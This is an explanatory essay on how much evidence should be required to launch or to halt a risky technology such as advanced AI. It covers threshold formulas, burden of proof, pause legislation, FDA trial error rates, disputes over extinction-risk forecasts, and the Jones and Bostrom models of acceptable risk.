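# How much evidence it takes to launch a risky technology, and how much to stop one

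## Launching and halting: the two decisions and the evidence each demands

Somebody has to decide whether to launch a technology that might cause a disaster, and somebody, often a different person, has to decide whether to stop it. Both decisions depend on how likely the disaster is, and both must be made before anyone knows. Yet people often seem to accept a fair case that things will go well as enough to start, while requiring a strong case that things will go badly before they support a ban. This difference matters for artificial intelligence because some of the people who build the most capable systems openly say that AI could do catastrophic harm.

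Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. At a conference in Washington in September 2025, an interviewer asked him for his "p(doom)", the field's slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term but gave a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025), and Anthropic continued to build AI.

A year later Jodey Arrington, a Republican congressman from Texas, warned against over-regulating AI companies and called erring on the side of innovation "the right initial posture", Foxhall and Dey report in *U.S. should err on the side of AI innovation, U.S. Rep. says* (2026). He accepted that someone should manage the risk, and he did not literally ask for proof of danger first. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who did graduate research on AI, comes nearer to asking for it. According to the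 Press Herald, he has ranked data privacy, antitrust and AI's influence on behaviour above the hypothetical end of humanity. In July 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on auditing AI developers. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That phrase specifies no probability, but it is a demanding condition because the danger must be close at hand, whereas a one-in-four chance of things going really badly, at no particular date, was compatible with building.

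Reporters still quote Amodei's figure, as AP does in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), but Amodei has softened it and made it conditional, without naming a new one. When CNN's Anderson Cooper asked him in September 2026 what chance he gave to AI killing all humans, he said there was some chance of things going wrong, "but it's not all that high". In the same answer, he said the chance was very low if the industry took the right paths and could exceed 10 per cent if it took the wrong ones (ANI, *Chance that things go wrong*). Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own range is 10 to 20 per cent, says that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess" (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

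The conditional version is more useful here. The 25 per cent was a forecast for a world in which many companies and several countries build AI, not an estimate of the risk that Anthropic's project adds. Amodei told Cooper that going too slowly would also raise the danger, by leaving the wrong people in charge of the technology. A decision to launch should depend on how much the launch changes the odds, so the 25 per cent alone doesn't show how much risk Anthropic is willing to accept.

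### Two thresholds, four decisions

The *launch threshold* is the highest probability of disaster at which an actor will still start or continue its own project. The *halt threshold* is the lowest probability of disaster at which an actor will try to stop a project, usually someone else's.

In a simple case, disaster can come only from the project itself. A laboratory director will run a hazardous experiment if she puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or less, but will campaign to shut down a rival's identical experiment only if she puts it at 60 per cent or more. Her decisions agree at 5 per cent, when she allows both experiments, and at 80 per cent, when she opposes both. At 30 per cent, she refuses to run the experiment herself but lets the rival run it, although the same people would die if it went wrong. Her different treatment of the two experiments between 10 and 60 per cent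 needs explaining.

Describing evidence as "modest" or "strong" obscures that band, because launching requires evidence of safety and halting requires evidence of danger. Someone whose single threshold is a 25 per cent chance of disaster launches once she is 75 per cent sure of a good outcome, and objects once she is more than 25 per cent sure of a bad one. With a single threshold, the two required levels of confidence always add up to 100 per cent. If she instead requires 60 per cent confidence of safety to launch and 90 per cent confidence of disaster to halt, they add up to 150. Her thresholds for the probability of disaster are then 40 and 90 per cent, and the extra 50 points are the width of the band between them. Asking each side to show that its case is "more likely than not" sets a single threshold of 50 per cent, which is very high for a catastrophe, so the rule is hardly a neutral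 compromise.

By this measure, the developer and the legislators in the opening example need not disagree at all. A developer who builds at a 25 per cent risk and a congressman who leaves him alone at that risk are both letting the project run, and each could have a single threshold of 30 per cent for both launching and halting. Their choices would reveal a gap between the two thresholds only if the congressman would have refused to build in the developer's position, with the same stakes. Or they may share a threshold but disagree about the probability. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks it far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Two people that far apart could share a halt threshold of 1 per cent and still vote on opposite sides of every bill to halt AI development.

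According to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*, Altman called a 10 per cent chance of AI destroying humanity by the end of the decade unacceptable and said OpenAI had not taken such a risk and would not. His threshold for launching is therefore below 10 per cent. He does not favour halting development, which is consistent with that threshold if he puts the chance well under 10 per cent. In the same interview he said that no gamble with humanity is OK, as Shontell reports in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (2026). Taken literally, that is a threshold of zero, which would rule out training any system he thought carried the slightest risk of this kind. A threshold also means little unless its holder specifies the disaster and the time frame. Altman's 10 per cent is not directly comparable with Amodei's 25, because Altman was talking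 about the end of humanity within a few years and Amodei about things going "really, really badly" at any time.

The two thresholds govern four decisions that public argument tends to treat as one: starting one's own project, stopping one's own, stopping another's, and letting another's continue. The launch threshold applies to the first two and the halt threshold to the last two. Dario Amodei has taken a position on each. His company, Anthropic, trains new models. Asked in September 2026 whether it would stop releasing more advanced ones, he said no, though it should test every generation properly. He rejected a complete ban on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work) because the world would lose the medical cures it could bring and other countries would build it anyway (both answers are in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). He would let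 his competitors continue, at a slower pace that the industry agrees on. Earlier that year, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) had complained that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". He is therefore building a technology whose risk he takes seriously while asking those who would stop it for better evidence. That could be a double standard, or it could follow from his belief that stopping has dangers of its own.

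Letting someone else's project continue is the easiest of the four decisions to overlook because it can consist of doing nothing, but it is still a decision for anyone with the power to intervene. The threshold for halting a project may also depend on how it would be halted. Someone might sign an open letter at a 5 per cent risk but want a law backed by prison terms only at 40 per cent.

### Who has to prove it, and how well

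Lawyers have long separated two questions that people often merge when they argue about technology. The *burden of proof* determines which side must produce evidence, and therefore which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be for that side to win.

Suppose a farmer sues a factory for poisoning her well. She carries the burden of proof, and the standard in a civil suit is that her claim is more likely true than not, so the factory wins if the evidence is evenly balanced. If a prosecutor charges the factory's owner with a crime over the same poisoning, the burden is still on the accuser, but the standard rises to proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts generally decline to express that standard as a number, though people commonly place it at around 90 per cent or higher. If the factory argues in the civil case that the farmer signed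 away her right to sue, the burden of proving that shifts to the factory, but the ordinary civil standard still applies.

In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, technology policy analyst Adam Thierer said that European regulation treats entrepreneurs as "guilty until proven innocent" of some theoretical future crime, while America's philosophy is to try first. His complaint is about who bears the burden of proof, but whether a project goes ahead also depends on how much evidence the regulator requires. A regulator could require developers to prove safety to a standard so lax that nearly every project passes. It could also leave the burden on objectors and still stop many projects by accepting thin evidence of danger.

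The burden of proof and the standard of proof together set a threshold. If objectors must show that disaster is more likely than not, the institution has a halt threshold of 50 per cent. If developers must show safety to 95 per cent confidence, it has a launch threshold of 5 per cent. In the debate over advanced AI, the evidence is usually inconclusive because it concerns systems that do not exist yet, so who bears the burden can alone decide the outcome.

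### Two ways to be wrong

Whoever decides can make two mistakes. A *false alarm* is stopping a project that would have turned out well, and a *missed danger* is allowing one that turns out badly. With the same evidence, a rule that makes one mistake rarer makes the other more common.

An invented example shows why. Out of 100 projects, 90 would turn out well and 10 are dangerous. An inspector cannot tell which are dangerous, so he sorts them by warning signs. Twelve show many signs, and 6 of those are dangerous. Another 27 show some signs, and 3 of those are dangerous. The remaining 61 show no signs, but 1 is dangerous.

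| Rule | Projects stopped | False alarms | Missed dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Stop those with many signs | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Stop those with some or many signs | 39 | 30 | 1 |
| Stop everything | 100 | 90 | 0 |

A project with many signs has a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous, and one with some signs has about an 11 per cent chance. An authority that lowers its halt threshold from 50 per cent to 10 per cent therefore moves from the second row to the third, stopping 3 more dangerous projects and 24 more harmless ones. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, but better evidence can reduce both. For example, if a more accurate inspection put 8 of the dangerous projects and only 2 of the harmless ones in the group with many signs, stopping that group would mean 2 false alarms and 2 missed dangers.

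The best row depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other, which the table doesn't show. For superintelligence, nobody can fill in such a table from records, because there aren't a hundred past cases to count.

### What a pause would stop

In the AI debate, a *pause* is a temporary stop to training or deploying the most capable AI systems, by one developer or by all. Training is the computation that produces a model, and deployment puts the model to use. A company can train a model without releasing it, or stop training and keep selling its existing models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would restrict both training and deployment. It covers systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence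 ban*. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was still unreleased, but models already on the market could apparently stay in use. The pause would last until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. The bill would also ban superintelligence itself, but that ban is permanent and therefore not a pause. "Slowing down" is a broader term. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) uses it to include a general fall in funding or a shift of researchers to safer work.

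A developer can pause its own work, and Altman says he would face his investors and do it. Developers could also agree on a pause among themselves. Congress could impose one on every American company by statute or, as in the FRONTIER Act, let the commerce secretary suspend companies whose conduct meets the test. A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make developers keep the technical means to suspend or shut down their systems. None of these measures would bind a Chinese laboratory, which is why Casar wants an "enforceable and verifiable treaty with China" alongside his pause, as MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* reports. In September 2026 none of the bills had become law, and President Trump had rejected calls for further regulation. The bills also place the burden of proof differently. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company can continue if the evidence is inconclusive, while the Sanders and Casar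 bill would stop the most advanced work before anyone has shown that a particular system is dangerous.

### Where a difference could come from

Suppose one person judges a project by a single set of gains and losses. At some probability of disaster, she is indifferent between the project going ahead and not. Below that probability she should want it to run, and above it she should want it not to, whoever is in charge, so the same threshold applies to launching and halting. If her two thresholds still differ, something outside this simple picture must explain the difference, and there are six candidates.

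Six factors might explain why launching and halting seem to demand different amounts of evidence. The stakes may differ, because whoever launches gets much of the gain while much of the harm falls on other people. Irreversibility may matter, since a stopped project can often restart but some disasters can't be undone. The number of deciders may matter too, because one developer can launch alone but a worldwide stop needs all of them. Defaults in law and custom determine what happens when nobody proves anything, and they can favour the project or its opponents. Coercion takes money and enforcement, and it may wrong the person coerced even when it prevents harm. The last factor is bias. Trying to impede someone else's project "can feel like it has a higher burden of proof", as Grace puts it, and that feeling may reflect one of the other five factors or have no basis.

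## How a threshold follows from gains, losses and the cost of stopping

The probability of disaster at which somebody is indifferent between launching and not launching depends on two quantities. Call B the gain if all goes well and L the loss if it doesn't, both in the same units and both relative to a world without the project. If p is the probability of disaster, the project's expected value (the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) is

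(1 − p)B − pL.

Not launching is worth zero. Launching therefore pays when (1 − p)B is larger than pL, which rearranges to

p < B/(B + L).

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 90, the launch threshold is a risk of 10/(10 + 90), or 10 per cent. At a 5 per cent risk, the project's expected value is 9.5 − 4.5 = 5, so it should go ahead. At 15 per cent, the expected value is 8.5 − 13.5 = −5, so it shouldn't.

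The decision not to launch has no separate threshold, because launching and not launching are two answers to the same question.

The formula can also show how someone values the gain relative to the loss, based on the risks they would accept or reject. Someone who would launch at a 25 per cent risk must value the gain at a third of the loss or more, while launching at a 1 per cent risk requires valuing it at only a ninety-ninth or more. Altman has called a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. If he reasons this way at all, he must value what AI could bring at less than a ninth of what extinction would destroy.

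Doctors have long used the same rule. *The threshold model revisited* sets out Pauker and Kassirer's model, which gives the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating a patient and not treating. In the notation of *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, that probability is 1/(1 + benefit/harm), where the benefit goes to patients who have the disease and the harm to those who don't. If stopping a project corresponds to treating a patient, the benefit is the avoided loss L and the harm is the forgone gain B, so the threshold is 1/(1 + L/B), which equals B/(B + L).

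### Paying to stop someone else

Now suppose the project belongs to someone else, and an onlooker counts the same gains and losses as its owner does. She can leave the project alone or try to stop it. Trying costs her K whether or not it works, and it works with probability q. If it works, the possible gain disappears along with the risk. For her K she therefore gets a probability q of avoiding an expected loss of pL − (1 − p)B, and the attempt pays when

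q[pL − (1 − p)B] > K,

which rearranges to

p > (B + K/q)/(B + L).

K/q is the average cost of a successful stop. If an attempt costs 5 and works half the time, K/q is 10. With the same gain of 10 and loss of 90, the halt threshold is (10 + 10)/100, or 20 per cent, which is twice the launch threshold.

At a 15 per cent risk, the project has an expected loss of 5, so the onlooker would not launch it herself. But an attempt to stop someone else's project costs 5 and has only an even chance of working, so it is worth just 2.5 to her. Between 10 and 20 per cent, it is therefore rational neither to launch such a project nor to try to stop someone else's. At 30 per cent, the expected loss is 20, so the attempt is worth 10, which is more than it costs.

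The table varies the size of the loss and the chance of success, with the gain fixed at 10 and the cost of trying at 5.

| Loss (L) | Chance that the attempt works (q) | Launch threshold | Halt threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 990 | 50% | 1% | 2% |
| 90 | 5% | 10% | none (the formula yields 110%) |
| 990 | 5% | 1% | 11% |

A larger disaster lowers both thresholds in the same proportion. When the loss L rises from 90 to 990, the gap between the thresholds shrinks from ten percentage points to one, but the halt threshold is still double the launch threshold. Their ratio is 1 + K/(qB), which doesn't depend on L. If the average cost of a successful stop exceeds the loss from the disaster, as in the third row, trying to stop isn't worthwhile even when disaster is certain.

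This lets us check whether a given gap is reasonable. Suppose someone would run a project with a possible loss of 990 at a 1 per cent risk, but would back a ban on it only at 50 per cent. For the cost of stopping to explain that gap, each successful stop would have to cost 490, which is 49 times the project's possible gain of 10. She may have other reasons for the gap, but if cost is her reason, she should be able to say where the 490 comes from.

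Medicine has a band between two thresholds too. According to *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, a doctor does nothing below the "test threshold", treats without testing above the "treatment threshold", and investigates further in between. She has two thresholds, even with one patient and one set of gains and losses, because testing gives her a third option. The onlooker's band is less comfortable than the doctor's because she is watching a project she thinks is a mistake, rather than collecting evidence.

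The halting formula is a simple extension of the standard rule, meant to isolate one cause of a gap. It leaves out other possible causes: unequal stakes, irreversibility, the number of deciders, defaults, bias and the wrong that coercion may do. It also assumes that a failed attempt to stop a project doesn't change how dangerous it is by making the people running it more careful or more secretive.

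The assumption that not launching is worth zero is also doubtful for AI. Amodei believes that going too slowly is dangerous too, so for him the world without the project is worse than zero. If it is worth −10, the launch threshold in the first example rises from 10 to 20 per cent and the halt threshold from 20 to 30 per cent. His belief can justify building at a higher risk, but if it applies equally to both decisions, it raises both thresholds by ten points and leaves the gap between them unchanged.

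### A threshold calculated from data

Researchers have calculated such thresholds for new medicines from measured gains and losses. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell, largely on the results of clinical trials. A useless drug can do well in a trial by luck, so trial designers conventionally set the pass mark to let through no more than 2.5 per cent of useless drugs, whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked what that error rate should be if the regulator weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting one that works.

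Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the calculation in an earlier working paper of the same title. They measured harm on a scale from 0 for no loss of health to 1 for death, using a study of the burden of disease in the United States in 2010. They put the harm from a useless drug's side effects at 0.07 per patient for every disease. The harm per patient from rejecting a drug that works was the severity of the disease, which they calculated by adding deaths to years lived with disability and dividing by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. They also counted harm during the trial, when some patients take a useless drug and everyone else waits for a good one. They assumed even odds that the drug works and looked for the trial size and pass mark with the lowest total expected harm.

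The table below shows their results for seven of the 25 diseases they covered. The last column is this report's own calculation of B/(B + L) from their figures, with the severity of the disease as the gain (B) and 0.07 as the loss (L).

| Disease | Severity | Optimal error rate (convention: 2.5%) | Approve if the chance that the drug is useless is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 91% |
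| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 88% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 87% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 79% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 59% |
| Breast cancer | 0.05 | 1.4% | 42% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 42% |

An error rate is different from a probability threshold. A rate of 2.5 per cent means that 2.5 out of every 100 useless drugs pass. The share of passing drugs that are useless can be higher or lower, because it also depends on how many useless drugs companies put into trials. A policy can combine a tolerant threshold with a strict error rate. For prostate cancer, a regulator who approves any drug with up to a 42 per cent chance of being useless still passes only 1.2 per cent of useless drugs, because a useless drug rarely does well enough in a trial with 2,414 patients in each arm to bring the chance that low.

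The published version gives ranges instead of single figures, 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. These still support the conclusion that a regulator who weighs harms consistently should demand much weaker evidence for some drugs than for others. Montazerhodjat and Lo also worked backwards to find what kind of disease would make the conventional 2.5 per cent threshold optimal. It would have to affect only 15,000 to 25,000 Americans and have a severity of 0.02 to 0.04, no worse than the mildest disease on their list.

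An anonymous FDA official told the drug-industry news outlet Pharmalot that the study was "an overly simplistic analysis", and that the agency already helps dying patients through its accelerated approval programme. The programme is a weak answer to the study's challenge to the standard of evidence, because it speeds up the process without lowering that standard. The charge of simplicity is fairer. The study uses a single value for the harm from side effects for every drug, which is crude, and its results are sensitive to the assumed chance, before the trial, that a drug works. Raising that chance from 50 to 60 per cent for a pancreatic cancer drug raises the optimal error rate from 27.9 to 51.2 per cent.

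The convention persists in the FDA's January 2026 draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), which covers trials whose main conclusion combines new data with what researchers believed beforehand. The first approach it proposes for designing such trials is to calibrate them to the rate at which useless drugs pass, which *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) describes as somewhat disappointing. For medical devices, *Leveraging Patient Preference Information in Medical Device Clinical Trial Design* describes how the same method could set the threshold from patients' preferences, since people with a serious illness and no good treatment may accept more uncertainty to get a device sooner.

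### When people dispute the probability

A drug regulator can look up how often past drugs have worked, but no such record exists for superintelligence. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should therefore not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster could base an estimate on how often similar events have happened, as car insurers do, but extinction through AI has no precedent. She could calculate it from a theory. That works fairly well for asteroids, because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, but no comparable theory covers technical progress and politics. Otherwise she has only her own judgement, and expert judgements differ enormously.

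In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with training and a strong record in prediction, gave 0.38 per cent. Among the AI experts, a quarter said 12 per cent or more and a quarter said 0.25 per cent or less. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with money at stake, but few changed their minds.

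Track records can't settle who is right, the two Princeton researchers argue. In their example, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another knows it too but never gives a probability below 1 per cent. The second forecaster exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet showing reliably that she is worse would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, a standard way of grading predictions, and about a trillion under the Brier score, another standard method. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to estimate high.

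This is a good argument against treating 3 per cent as a measurement, but a much weaker one for Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation that governments reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Companies currently build AI by default, so a government that declines to estimate p lets development continue, and therefore acts as though p were below its halt threshold. A reader raises a related objection in a comment under the essay, asking how, if the forecasts are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the danger.

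Their better argument concerns legitimacy. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Those who want restrictions must therefore justify their probabilities, a burden they call "asymmetric" in a footnote. They don't object to companies using the same forecasts for their own decisions, so a company may launch based on a guess that a government may not use to stop it. This gap between the two thresholds comes from a view about state power. Unreliable forecasts could not create it, since a bad estimate is just as bad for the company as for the government.

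The dispute over p also matters less often than it seems to. With thresholds of 10 and 20 per cent, the median expert and the median superforecaster would both let the project run, although the expert puts the risk eight times as high. With thresholds of 1 and 2 per cent, the superforecaster would launch the project and the expert would stop it. Disagreement about the probability changes the decision only if a threshold lies between the two estimates, so people who disagree could first check whether one does. The tournament asked about AI as a whole, so its figures can only stand in for the risk of a single project.

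The threshold, B/(B + L), depends on how large someone thinks the loss L is. If they count every life that might ever follow ours, L becomes so large that the threshold is practically zero, and almost any risk is enough to rule out launching. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. They are right to be wary of this reasoning, but L is still very large if we count only the people alive today.

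### Ranges and worst cases

Someone who can't defend a single probability may still be able to defend a range. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes that experts state separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe, and leave the rest as ignorance. In his example, you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for rolling a star, which he calls Belief, is 1/6 because one face is known to have a star. The three hidden faces might all have stars too, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6.

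The decision can depend on whether the rest of an expert's percentage represents ignorance or evidence of safety. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15 and 20 per cent confident of catastrophe. If they don't know about the remaining 85 and 80 per cent, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32 per cent. If they have positive evidence of safety instead, a standard way of combining the same two figures gives about 4 per cent. With thresholds of 10 and 20 per cent, 32 per cent is high enough to justify stopping the project and 4 per cent is low enough to launch it. Lohn admits that different methods of combining evidence can give strange and conflicting results, and that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to quantify the unknowable.

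Acting on a range also requires a decision rule. In *Personalized patient care under uncertainty*, Manski (2024) recommends discarding any option that is dominated, meaning another option is at least as good in every possible case and better in some. He says there are various reasonable ways to choose among the remaining options, but no optimal one.

Suppose the risk lies somewhere between 2 and 15 per cent, with a gain of 10 and a loss of 90 as before. Stopping someone else's project is dominated by letting it continue, because the whole range is below the halt threshold of 20 per cent. Launching one's own is not dominated, since its expected value is 8 at a risk of 2 per cent and −5 at 15 per cent. Reasonable people with the same evidence and stakes can therefore disagree about whether to launch. A cautious person who judges each option by its worst expected value won't launch, because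 −5 is worse than the zero she gets by not launching. Someone who wants to minimise her largest possible regret will launch, because she would rather risk an expected loss of 5 than forgo an expected gain of 8.

A stricter worst-case rule ignores probabilities and compares only the worst possible outcome of each option. Someone who follows it will never launch a project that could end in disaster. But she also won't try to stop anyone else's project unless she is certain to succeed. The worst result of trying is that she fails, the disaster happens anyway, and she loses 95 instead of 90.

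## Whose gains and losses are counted

The result of the formula B/(B + L) depends on whose gains and losses are counted. For the project with a gain of 10 and a loss of 90, everyone together should accept a risk of up to 10 per cent. Suppose the company behind it keeps the whole gain but would bear only 10 of the loss. The other 80 is an *external cost*, because it would fall on people who have no part in the decision. The company's own launch threshold is then 10/(10 + 10), or 50 per cent.

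At a 30 per cent risk, the company's expected gain is 7 − 3 = 4, so it goes ahead. Everyone else's expected loss is 30 per cent of 80, or 24, so the expected loss to people as a whole is 20. The company can make this choice without misjudging the risk or being unusually reckless.

The threshold rises because the company's share of the gain is larger than its share of the loss. If it had a tenth of each, its threshold would be 1/(1 + 9), the same 10 per cent as for everyone together. If it kept a tenth of the gain but bore half the loss, its threshold would be about 2 per cent, which is too cautious. An AI company whose product cures diseases would keep only part of what the cures are worth, so its threshold could be too high or too low. AI executives would die in an extinction along with everyone else, but an executive may still have a higher threshold than her neighbour, because she has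 the same life to lose and may have far more to gain, in money or a place in history.

External costs can explain why a company launches too readily, but they don't by themselves explain why outsiders would hesitate to stop it. If outsiders stand to lose 80 and gain nothing, and a successful stop costs them 10 on average, they should try to stop the project once the risk passes 12.5 per cent. That halt threshold is well below the company's launch threshold of 50 per cent, which is the reverse of the usual complaint. Outsiders become reluctant when the loss is spread thinly. If 80 people would each lose 1, none of them will spend 10 to prevent it, even if disaster is certain, unless they can share the cost.

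### Extinction risk in exchange for wealth

A law that made the company pay for all the harm would bring its threshold back to 10 per cent, but nobody could collect damages after human extinction. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) instead considers a planner who counts everyone equally. The planner has an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, five times the usual American rate, but might kill everyone, and must choose how many years to use it.

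Jones first puts a monetary value on the lives at risk. Americans' trade-offs between money and small risks of death imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. If running the AI for another year carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction, the expected loss is 6 per cent of a year's consumption. The gain is 10 per cent, so the planner continues. At a 2 per cent annual risk, the loss is 12 per cent, and the planner should switch the AI off at once. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up", and the decision depends on which one is used.

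In the 1 per cent case, the planner eventually stops, because as people get richer they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. How soon depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much as today, and accepts a total extinction risk of about one in three. When γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent. When γ is 3, the total risk is 2 per cent.

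The drop is so steep because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. If death is scored at 0 and an average American's life today at 6, then with γ at 2 the ceiling is 7, so even infinite wealth adds only 1. A gamble between infinite wealth and death therefore has a gain of 1 and a loss of 6, and the threshold is 1/7, or 14 per cent. Jones's figure for this gamble is half that, because ordinary growth would raise well-being towards the ceiling anyway.

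That figure comes from his second model, in which the planner faces a one-time extinction risk when adopting AI. The table gives the highest risk the planner should accept. "Longer lives" means that AI also cuts the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
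|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The top row is the least believable. With γ at exactly 1, infinite consumption would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and points to a large economic literature that uses higher values of γ. In the lower rows, longer lives matter far more than wealth. Extra years of life don't run into the ceiling the way extra money does, and Jones says they are "in the same units" as the risk of dying.

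Jones's planner also counts people who haven't been born yet, but gives them less weight the later they live. Giving them more weight makes the planner more careful if AI brings only wealth. For infinite consumption with γ at 2, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. But if AI also halves the death rate, a lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation would live longer too. Jones offers a simpler case in which the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. Twice as many people are then alive at any time, and a planner who adds up their well-being without discounting would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of extinction.

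This result depends on the planner having to adopt AI now or never. If AI could deliver the same long lives a century later at a much lower risk, later generations would lose almost nothing from the delay. Jones acknowledges that he leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until the risk has fallen. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to examine pauses. After correcting an error in his code in August 2025, he reported cases in which some pause is better than none.

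In Jones's model, the threshold differs even among people alive today. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth six times annual consumption to the average American, but only two and a half times to someone who consumes half as much. At a 2 per cent annual risk, the poorer person should want the AI to run, while the average American should want it off. A planner who uses the average American's figure therefore puts that person's preference ahead of the poorer person's.

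### Counting only the people alive now

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), is known for arguing that the enormous number of people who might live in the future makes extinction uniquely bad. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only what would be best for people who already exist, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view, and leaves the wider question to later work. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

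His first model has two options, launching immediately or never. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, which has probability p, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, so p must be below 97.1 per cent. In B/(B + L), B is the gain of 1,360 years and L is the loss of 40.

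That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the threshold would be 20/60, or 33.3 per cent. If it doubled life expectancy, as in Jones's model, the threshold would be 50 per cent. Jones gets less than 30 per cent with γ at 2, mainly because his planner discounts the future and most of the extra years come late.

The model also assumes that nothing else will extend lives. Bostrom acknowledges that if people became confident that ordinary medicine would soon slow age-related decline by 90 per cent, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch, since most people alive now could expect to live to see it.

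"Now or never" is a poor description of the actual choice, so Bostrom next lets safety research reduce the risk over time. Waiting then has a benefit, a safer launch, and a cost, the people who die before it. With 40 years of life left on average, about 2.5 per cent of people die in each year of waiting. His equations imply a new launch threshold of

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the rate after a successful one, and r the rate at which safety work reduces the remaining risk. When r is zero, this is the familiar 97.1 per cent. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the threshold falls to about 19 per cent, and if it removes half, to about 3 per cent.

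Someone who would accept a 90 per cent risk rather than never have superintelligence should still refuse to launch at a 20 per cent risk if waiting a year would halve it. With an initial risk of 20 per cent, the best wait is about eight months if safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, and 2.6 years if it removes half. With an initial risk of 50 per cent, the best wait is 9.4 years at the slower rate and 3.9 years at the faster one.

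Bostrom then discounts future years by 3 per cent a year, makes life after a successful launch twice as good as life now, and gives each extra year somewhat less value than the one before. With these changes, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show that someone who faces an initial risk of 50 per cent should wait 8.4 years if safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and launch when the risk is 20.6 per cent. If safety work removes half the remaining risk each year, she should wait 3.6 years and launch at 4.2 per cent. If it makes no progress, she should launch immediately if the risk is 50 per cent and never launch if it is 80 per cent.

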